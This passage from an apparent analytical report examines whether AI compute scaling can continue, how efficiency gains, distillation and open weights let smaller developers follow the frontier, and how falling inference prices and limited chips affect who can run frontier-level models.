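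Dettmers's second premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Physical resources interfere with one another as people gather more of them in one place, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. For years, exponential improvements in chips offset the rising requirements. Dettmers says that performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lower-precision numbers. Linear progress now needs exponentially growing spending. He concluded that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", and that improvements to whole racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027.

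If Dettmers is right, the leaders' data centres could become a burden. A rival might overtake them with far fewer chips if it improves its software faster than they can improve their models by scaling. He cites the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai as examples of getting near the frontier with few resources.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that hardware constraints are real but argues that developers waste most of the hardware they have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that the models available at the time lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and had not yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest ones.

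Better utilisation can't sustain growth for long. Raising it from 20% to 100%, which no real system would reach, is a fivefold gain, or about one year's growth in training compute. Halving the precision from 8 to 4 bits might double the speed again. Dettmers is right that such gains run out, because two more halvings would leave each number with a single bit. The gains Fu describes therefore only delay the limit by a year or two.

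Dettmers's claim that chips have stopped improving is less convincing. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain may come from the rack-level improvements that Dettmers expected to end soon, but it contradicts the idea that only spending could still raise output.

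His forecast runs until December 2027. The results of 2026 count against it so far, because chip sales, site sizes and plans for 2028 all kept growing. The frontier on the ECI also continued to rise by about 14 points a year, although he had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. GPT-6 Astra fits Fu's prediction that models trained on newer clusters would be better, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chips.

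His premise that linear progress needs exponential resources fits the ECI but not task length. Progress on both measures still requires compute to keep growing, which leaves open what happens when that growth slows.

### What slower growth in compute would delay

Whitfill and colleagues try to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their rule that halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon depends on the assumption that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute.

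OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 imply that compute will grow at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If compute grows this way, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays longer tasks more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and then starts doubling every 14. A task length one doubling away is reached 7 months late, and one six doublings away is reached three and a half years late. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the same task length, which adds another 16 months of delay.

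Whitfill and colleagues also tested two of their assumptions. Counting human researchers as well as compute makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption that each doubling of compute always helps equally matters far more. When their forecast included the slight levelling-off in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, but this large increase rests on data from just two model families.

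*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder effect, because companies that can't buy more compute may invest more in algorithms. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute is the only limit on research, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Ruling this out was easier to justify in 2025 than it is now that METR has measured time horizons of 12 hours or more.

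Recent growth also conflicts with their rule. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, while growth in training compute has stayed steady and growth in new chip capacity has fallen. Something besides the amount of compute must have sped it up. Slower compute growth could still bring the time horizon's growth down from this faster rate, but the past ratio between the two growth rates is a poor guide to how much.

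At the faster pace, doubling every four months, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to one month (about 167 working hours) by mid-2027, before compute growth slows in OpenAI's projections. It would reach one year in the second half of 2028. If that pace lasted, a slowdown would mainly delay AI's ability to do tasks that take people a year or more, and to do month-long tasks reliably.

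## How far efficiency gains and know-how reach followers

When compute grows more slowly, a follower depends more on better algorithms and data. In the convergence model, every developer gets the same 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, as soon as the first developer does. Large companies seem to come fairly close to that. Developers on small budgets probably don't, because leaders keep some methods secret and some of the best public methods work much better with more compute.

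Gan models sharing in a different way. Knowledge from the leader closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, on top of what the follower's own research achieves. If the leader gains v units of capability a month and the follower's research gains u, the gap G changes each month by

v − u − δ × G

and settles at (v − u) / δ. With v = 1, u = 0.5 and δ = 10%, it settles at 5 units, so the follower stays five months behind. Without any diffusion, the gap would grow by half a unit every month. Slow diffusion can therefore turn a growing lag into a constant one, and a leader that halves the leakage doubles the lag. (This version holds both research speeds constant, while Gan lets them rise with capability.)

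### Papers, people and open weights

A published paper makes an idea available to everyone at once, but it seldom contains everything a developer needs to use the idea well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an older training procedure, with batches larger than 128. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than its successor, Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform nearly as well. Researchers also took years to learn how best to scale transformers.

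People who change jobs take such settings with them, along with knowledge of what failed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Companies find out which ideas fail by running expensive experiments. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, so a rival that knows which experiments to skip could save a lot of compute. No published study appears to measure how much the gap narrows when staff change companies.

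Releasing a model's weights gives others its capabilities, but not the data or training recipe behind them. Small developers rely heavily on open weights. In one dataset of models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models. But open weights let users match only the released model, and only once its owner chooses to release it.

Once a company demonstrates a new capability, its rivals also know that the effort is worth funding. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that large-scale compute makes mistakes in copying matter less. With 2026 levels of compute, even a badly built transformer would easily beat the older LSTM networks, perhaps with a 100-fold gain in efficiency instead of the 1,000-fold gain from a well-built one. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a well-funded follower can get many details wrong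 and still capture most of the benefit.

Raman and colleagues provide some evidence against strong imitation of individual skills. Using LM Arena ratings, they tested whether a developer's next model was better at a skill when its best rival was stronger there, allowing for the strength of the developer's previous model. They found no such improvement. A rival 10 points stronger was associated with a next model 0.8 points weaker, give or take about 2.3 points. The test can't detect know-how that improves every developer's models, because it removes any change common to all of them in a given quarter.

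### What developers keep to themselves

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate shared progress from the efficiency of particular developers. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their regression is

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

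where y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress that everyone shares, the developer term captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute. At the same compute, for example, the latest group of models scored 0.69 higher on the left-hand scale than the earliest, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5.

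- Shared progress multiplied effective compute 7.5-fold over the period. The midpoints of the first and last groups are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.
- Among developers of smaller models, some used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.
- Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

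The shared figure is close to the one used in the convergence model, but it is fragile. All of the gain came between the first and second of the three periods. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to major developers, their coefficients imply only about a twofold gain, which isn't statistically significant. For those developers' larger models, the implied gain is about 50-fold.

The 61-fold difference reflects more than secret algorithms, because Mertens and colleagues also count high-quality datasets and "teacher models" as secret sauce. Microsoft is one of the two highest-scoring companies, and Epoch AI cites its Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. If a stronger model wrote much of a small model's training text, the small model looks extremely efficient because its compute total leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

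Efficiency differs much less among the companies at or near the frontier. The estimated efficiency of Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is about 5 to 13 times that of small developers, so these companies differ from one another by less than threefold. Some of the estimates are too imprecise to rank the companies.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. The corrected score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to 85% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. This is a gain of 2.5 points on the regression's scale. Extra compute contributes 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and company efficiency 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency relative to other OpenAI models subtracts 1.3.

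The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate and looks too high, since it is eight times what Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the increase since Llama 2 would be about 630-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the same coefficient, that increase would account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute was still the dominant factor.

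A company with enough chips can therefore come close to the frontier without knowing its rivals' secrets, while one with too few will probably fall behind however clever its methods are. However, the regression counts the ability to use a huge cluster as part of the effect of compute. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that much research on model design has made larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A newcomer that bought 100,000 chips without this knowledge might get far less from them than the regression predicts.

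Methods matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold, and companies' own efficiency gains contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even a method that everyone knows can help the leader more than followers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute a developer would need without the improvement divided by the compute it needs with it. Josephson described the paper's experiments.

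The transformer is the main example of a gain that depends on scale. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, a small transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an English-to-German translation system that needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. For translation into French, a larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a system that needed 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold saving. Older networks read a text one token at a time, while a transformer compares all the tokens at once. This adds a lot of overhead, which is worthwhile only when there are enough data and chips to use the parallelism.

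Other methods depend on scale for more mundane reasons. For example, a mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it needs enough data to train them all and enough linked chips to hold them.

Scaling laws show how such a gain grows. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−α′) with the new one, where α′ is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives

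compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations, the efficiency gain of modern transformers over LSTMs rises 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute therefore gets only about an eleventh of the leader's gain from the same published invention.

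It also means that the leader's efficiency seems to improve every year without any new invention. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design gives the same twofold benefit at every size. A developer whose compute never grows gets the transformer's benefit once and then gains no more efficiency until somebody invents something else.

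Improvements that do help at small scale achieve less together than their separate gains suggest. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured over an LSTM, including the transformer's, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together achieved only 7.9-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly describes progress in core learning algorithms as the transformer plus "maybe another 10×" since 2018.

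These results come from tiny models, and the extrapolated totals are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Forethought thinks the results may understate how much the gains depend on scale, because other studies estimate that mixture-of-experts designs give a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both cases the gain rises with compute. Gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since a model that almost never succeeds at a task has few successes to learn from, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

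Better data partly makes up for this. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect filtering matters less for large models, which also have the capacity to learn from messy text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when compute was high enough. Public data may therefore be the one kind of shared progress that favours small developers.

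Still, the recipes and data together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year. This is probably the closest available figure to a direct measurement of what a fixed-budget developer gains from public sources, since $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP in the convergence model. If efficiency improves 1.57-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, such a developer's effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, and its distance from the loss floor halves every 5.7 years instead of every 3.3. The experiment left out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and distillation, so a developer that used them could do better.

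### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

The fastest published estimates are more than ten times the slowest. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long a developer with a tenth of another's compute would take to make up the difference at each rate, ignoring gains from cheaper chips.

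| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average model at a given compute, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 | 1.8 |
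| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Capability across many benchmarks | 6 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct method | Less compute for the same capability | 10 | 1.0 |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from whether they follow the average model or the best. MIRI's analysis tracks how the least compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls over time. The median decline across score levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, shared progress was 7.5-fold, while over roughly the same period the minimum compute for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold once small developers were included. Models from a single company can differ 41-fold in efficiency, so the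 best of several hundred will be far ahead of the average.

The estimates also differ in what they count. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues counts only gains in the initial training on text. MIRI's estimate includes everything that raises a benchmark score, such as reasoning, distillation and synthetic data. Some of that progress moves compute elsewhere instead of saving it. A reasoning model may need less training compute because it uses more when it answers, and a distilled model relies on compute that someone else has already used to train another model.

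Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the choice of test. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* shows that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold with the accuracy threshold. Older methods can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute than newer ones but would need vastly more to reach a hard one, so the estimated gain is larger when the threshold is harder.

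The 2024 study's estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the study can't separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of efficiency gains could be up to nine times slower. Direct comparisons between models avoid this assumption but are extremely noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that would be a 244-million-fold (5¹²) gain in a year. The difference more likely reflects inefficient use of compute in Grok 4.

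Critics of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised the same problem with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Critics also pointed out that later developers may have trained with the benchmarks in mind, which is harder to correct for. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The estimate in Epoch AI's post is about 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

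MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which determines how long followers lag. Catch-up can be faster because followers learn from the leader's outputs and know which results are possible. If a follower's efficiency improved 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's capability after about nine months. But that rate describes the first follower to catch up, which probably has expert staff and access to strong models. An ordinary follower is more likely to improve at the average rate of about 3.5-fold a year and take nearly two years.

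### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and q is the probability that the student gives to each, training minimises

−Σ log q(yₜ)

A developer that has the teacher's parameters can do better. It can also see the probability p(v) that the teacher gave to every possible token v at each position, and minimise

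−Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log qₜ(v)

A student model can learn from the probabilities its teacher model assigns to each possible next word, but outsiders who pay for access to a closed model usually see only the text.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving for a company that distils its own model. A company that distils a rival's model does get the full saving, because the rival has already trained the teacher.

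Distillation makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach, as Epoch AI points out, but doesn't by itself produce capabilities beyond those of existing models. Some skills also transfer poorly. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's written reasoning did better than before in most tests. But the method had limited effect on three tasks, including one on spotting formal fallacies, and a stronger teacher did not consistently help with those. A follower that trains this way may improve broadly and still have gaps that don't show in its average score.

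In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to extract Claude's capabilities without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic itself, which competes with the three companies. Anthropic also says distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard practice ends and misuse begins.

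Sixteen million exchanges are too few to replace ordinary training. If each averages 2,000 tokens, they total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They could matter much more in the later stages of training, which use far less data. With SERA, Dettmers and colleagues needed only 7,000 recorded attempts to match a stronger model on one codebase.

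Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) says distillation lets Chinese laboratories improve their models rapidly. No published study appears to measure how much it has narrowed the gap, and the closest evidence is indirect. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress, but got similar results when they included them in another analysis. This weakly suggests that distillation isn't the main source of measured efficiency gains, though developers often don't disclose whether they used it. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, says distillation doesn't fully explain why Chinese developers are catching up.

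### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of efficiency under restricted compute. Its final training run took about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, on weaker chips, and its results were as good or better. Sanderson and colleagues consider this comparison an unreliable measure of how much the mixture-of-experts design helps, because the chips differed and DeepSeek also made several other improvements. They prefer a controlled comparison from a paper on Google's Switch Transformer, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary one. They also note that some people doubt DeepSeek's reported figures.

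Comparing DeepSeek with Llama overstates DeepSeek's efficiency if, as one of MIRI's critics says, Meta used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Mertens and colleagues find nothing exceptional about DeepSeek. Across all its models in their data, they estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and their coefficient for Meta is higher. However, their compute formula, six times parameters times tokens, overstates the compute used to train mixture-of-experts models unless it counts only the parameters active for each token.

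Very small developers can't easily copy this kind of efficiency. DeepSeek's run would have occupied 2,000 chips for 58 days and cost about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Its chief executive has said that chip bans, not money, were the company's problem. A mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic much more than memory, because each token uses only a few experts but all of them have to be available. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take nine 80-gigabyte H100s, and training requires additional memory.

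## What it costs to run a frontier-level model

Someone who can't train DeepSeek-V3 can still download and run it, given enough memory. Training a model, running one copy and running many copies take different resources, so a physical limit can block one of these activities and hardly affect the others.

| What an actor can do | What it needs | What is likely to run short |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model of a given level | A large linked cluster for weeks or months, data and know-how | Power at one site, linked chips, text |
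| Run one copy | The model's parameters and enough memory to hold them | Memory |
| Run very many copies | Many chips and a constant supply of electricity | Total chips and total power |

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion. One copy of the model running at 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years to generate that many.

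A shortage of power at single sites would delay the leader's next training run, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running models that already exist. Copies of a model don't have to exchange data, so a company can spread them over many small sites. Each copy still needs chips and power for as long as it runs, so the total supply of both limits how many copies can run at once.

### Fitting a model into memory

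Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 525 GB. A top gaming card has 32 GB, so holding the parameters alone would take 17 cards. Seven H100s with 80 GB each could barely hold the parameters.

Like DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 4 uses only part of its parameters for each token but has to keep all of them in memory. If, for illustration, 50 billion were active at a time, the computer would have to read 25 GB of parameters for every token the model writes. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than the memory on graphics cards but slower. At 200 GB a second, the model could write at most eight tokens a second. A patient reader could tolerate that speed, but an agent would need about 35 hours to write a million tokens.

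A company with many users can read a block of parameters once and apply it to several requests together. It therefore pays much less per token than someone who runs the model for one person, even on identical chips.

### A fixed running budget

The second part of Gundlach and colleagues' convergence argument considers a user who pays to run models but doesn't train them. This user can spend 10⁻⁸ dollars per token, or one cent per million tokens. Running costs depend mainly on a model's size, so falling prices let the user run ever larger models.

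1. The price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year. This is the slowest rate in an Epoch AI study whose estimates went up to 900-fold. The user can therefore run a model that is effectively nine times as large each year.
2. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute rises with the square of model size, so nine times the size corresponds to 81 times the training compute.
3. Better training algorithms add another factor of 2.8. The effective compute behind the model that the user can afford grows about 227-fold a year.
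4. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so the user gains on the leader by a factor of about 16 annually.

If the user starts with a model that has a thousandth of the leader's effective compute, the gap closes in ln 1000 / ln 16.2, or about 2.5 years. It then stays closed, because the user can run the leader's best model. The developer with a fixed training budget approaches the leader's loss but never reaches it.

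Step 3 partly repeats step 1, because better training is one reason prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the error to be small. Leaving out step 3 would lengthen the wait to 3.9 years.

The user also depends on someone else to train the larger model and then either release its parameters or sell access to it near cost. If the leader keeps its best model private or charges a high markup, the gap stays open however cheap computation becomes.

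With step 3 included, the gap closes only if prices fall by a factor of more than about 2.2 each year (p² × 2.8 > 14, where p is the yearly factor).

### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford finding that the price for models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

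Price per token can mislead because one model may generate ten times as many tokens as another to answer the same question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates the cost of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. The 90% intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for the mathematics test.

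*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of how fast prices are falling. It estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu relates the list prices of hundreds of models to a capability scale built from benchmark scores.

The last column of the table applies each rate to the fixed running-budget model, for a user who starts with a thousandth of the leader's effective compute.

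| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Cost of a given score | 11.7-fold | 2.1 |
| Assumption in the model | Price per token, slowest case | 9-fold | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Cost of a given score | 5.3-fold | 4.0 |
| Zhu | List price per token of models on sale | 1.7-fold | Never |

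Zhu's index covers everything on sale, while the others focus on models that are cheap for what they can do. A user on a tight budget buys those, so the faster rates fit the model better. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, prices on the science questions fell 3.8-fold a year rather than 5.3-fold.

The age of a capability makes a larger difference. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (Hindustan Times) reports Roodman's finding that costs fall about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, those rates would reduce costs about 75-fold and 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on the science questions, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The most striking examples therefore involve new capabilities. *The Price of Intelligence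 is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725-fold in under 18 months.

Age doesn't explain everything. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a level that only seven models had reached in January 2025, and it fell just 57% a year. The price dropped in steps, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Starting or ending a study a few months earlier can therefore give quite a different rate.

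The capability scale is another source of doubt. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly fall shrank from 40% to 29%. The models stayed in almost exactly the same order, but the distances between them changed, and the index depends on both.

These estimates track prices, and a seller can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, which doesn't lower the cost for someone who runs the same model on their own chips. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to serve. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Dividing out hardware improvements leaves a fall of roughly threefold a year from better algorithms. On mathematics, that accounts for less than half of the 11.7-fold fall (on a logarithmic scale), and much of the rest may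 reflect competition.

Lower running costs also don't necessarily help followers at the leader's expense. Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies also keep making older levels of performance cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is an OpenAI model. But in November 2025, open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and middle prices on the science questions, while closed models had the top scores.

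### More compute per answer

In the fixed running-budget model, the effective size of the leader's model grows about 2.2-fold a year, while the price of running a model of a given size falls ninefold. Running the newest frontier model should therefore get about four times cheaper per token every year, which is a testable prediction.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Zhu's data don't show the predicted fall in price per token either, because new models tend to arrive at about the same price as the ones they surpass. The cost of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and reasoning models use many more tokens. The model holds the budget per token constant and leaves out how many tokens an answer takes.

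A user with a constant budget per answer can fall steadily behind the frontier. Suppose the cost of the newest frontier model triples every year, and the cost of any level already reached falls fivefold a year. For each year of the leader's progress that the user covers, the lag then grows by ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68 years, so the user advances at 59% of the leader's speed. If frontier costs rise 18-fold a year and prices fall tenfold, the user advances at 44%. A developer with a fixed training budget advances at 52% to 55%, so a fixed running budget isn't necessarily better.

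The evidence that frontier costs are rising steeply is thin, because each benchmark has only five to seven record holders. It also varies by task. About half of the progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending. Spending made much less difference on mathematics and software engineering, and a 10-cent model matched the mathematics score a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier.

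Extra compute per answer also brings diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula for letting a model try a question k times and checking the results:

ln(success rate) ≈ a × k^b, where a and b are negative

With illustrative values of −1 for a and −0.3 for b, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, 10 attempts 61%, 100 attempts 78% and 1,000 attempts 88%. A user who can afford a tenth as many attempts as the leader trails by 24 points when the leader makes 10 attempts, but by only 10 points when the leader makes 1,000. Their success rates eventually converge, as other bounded measures do, even if the leader's budget for attempts grows exponentially faster. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when the leader's budgets for training and running models both grow.

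One can compare the cost of running an AI agent with a person's wages. Ord has asked whether the hourly cost of agents is rising along with their time horizon, the length of task they can do. If the time horizon doubles while the cost of a run triples, each hour of human work that the agent replaces costs 50% more. If that continued, agents would be able to do very long tasks but would be too expensive to use for them.

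Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether the trend in task length depends on ever higher spending. It estimated an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task that a model has a better than even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. This horizon has grown as fast as the ordinary one. Among the tasks that models complete, the longer ones are cheaper relative to human labour, probably because models succeed only on long tasks that happen to need little computation. These results are good evidence that the trend does not depend on ever higher spending, but weaker evidence about the typical long task, since an employer may not know in advance which ones will be cheap.

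Costs could still rise for harder work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts Ord's argument that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But it notes that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

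### Reaching consumer hardware

To run locally on one gaming card, a model has to fit in the card's memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough for a single top gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old. It also relies on benchmarks, and developers may have tuned small models to these more closely than large ones, so the lag in everyday use was probably longer.

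Increases in graphics card memory explain little of this. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB of memory in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025. At 4 bits per parameter, 32 GB holds at most 64 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in Mistral Large 4, and that leaves no room for the text the model is working on.

Ordinary algorithmic progress is also too slow to explain the short lag on consumer hardware. If training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, making a model 16 times smaller with no loss of performance takes about five and a half years. Developers shrink models faster by training small ones on far more text than the rule recommends, or by distilling larger ones. Both methods use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. A short lag therefore depends on well-funded developers continuing to train small models and give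 them away.

### Having the weights but few chips

Anyone who downloads or steals a frontier model can do only as much work with it as their chips allow. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. If Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB, 115 GB remains for the text that agents running on the model are working on. Assuming 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with 100,000 tokens in context needs 10 GB, so the server can run about 11 such agents at once.

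If a third of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in 2025 ran this model in the same way, they would support about 780,000 agents. The two actors' models would score the same on every benchmark, but OpenAI could do about 70,000 times as much work. Fogelson and colleagues treat the economic value of that difference as an open question. It probably varies by field, and a company with ten customers gains little from a million agents.

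The difference in capacity also tends to grow. The world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold per year, but only a factor of 1.8 came from getting more work out of each unit of computing power. An actor that never adds chips would get only that 1.8-fold growth, so its share of the total would fall by more than half each year. Epoch AI expects that the chips companies are now installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

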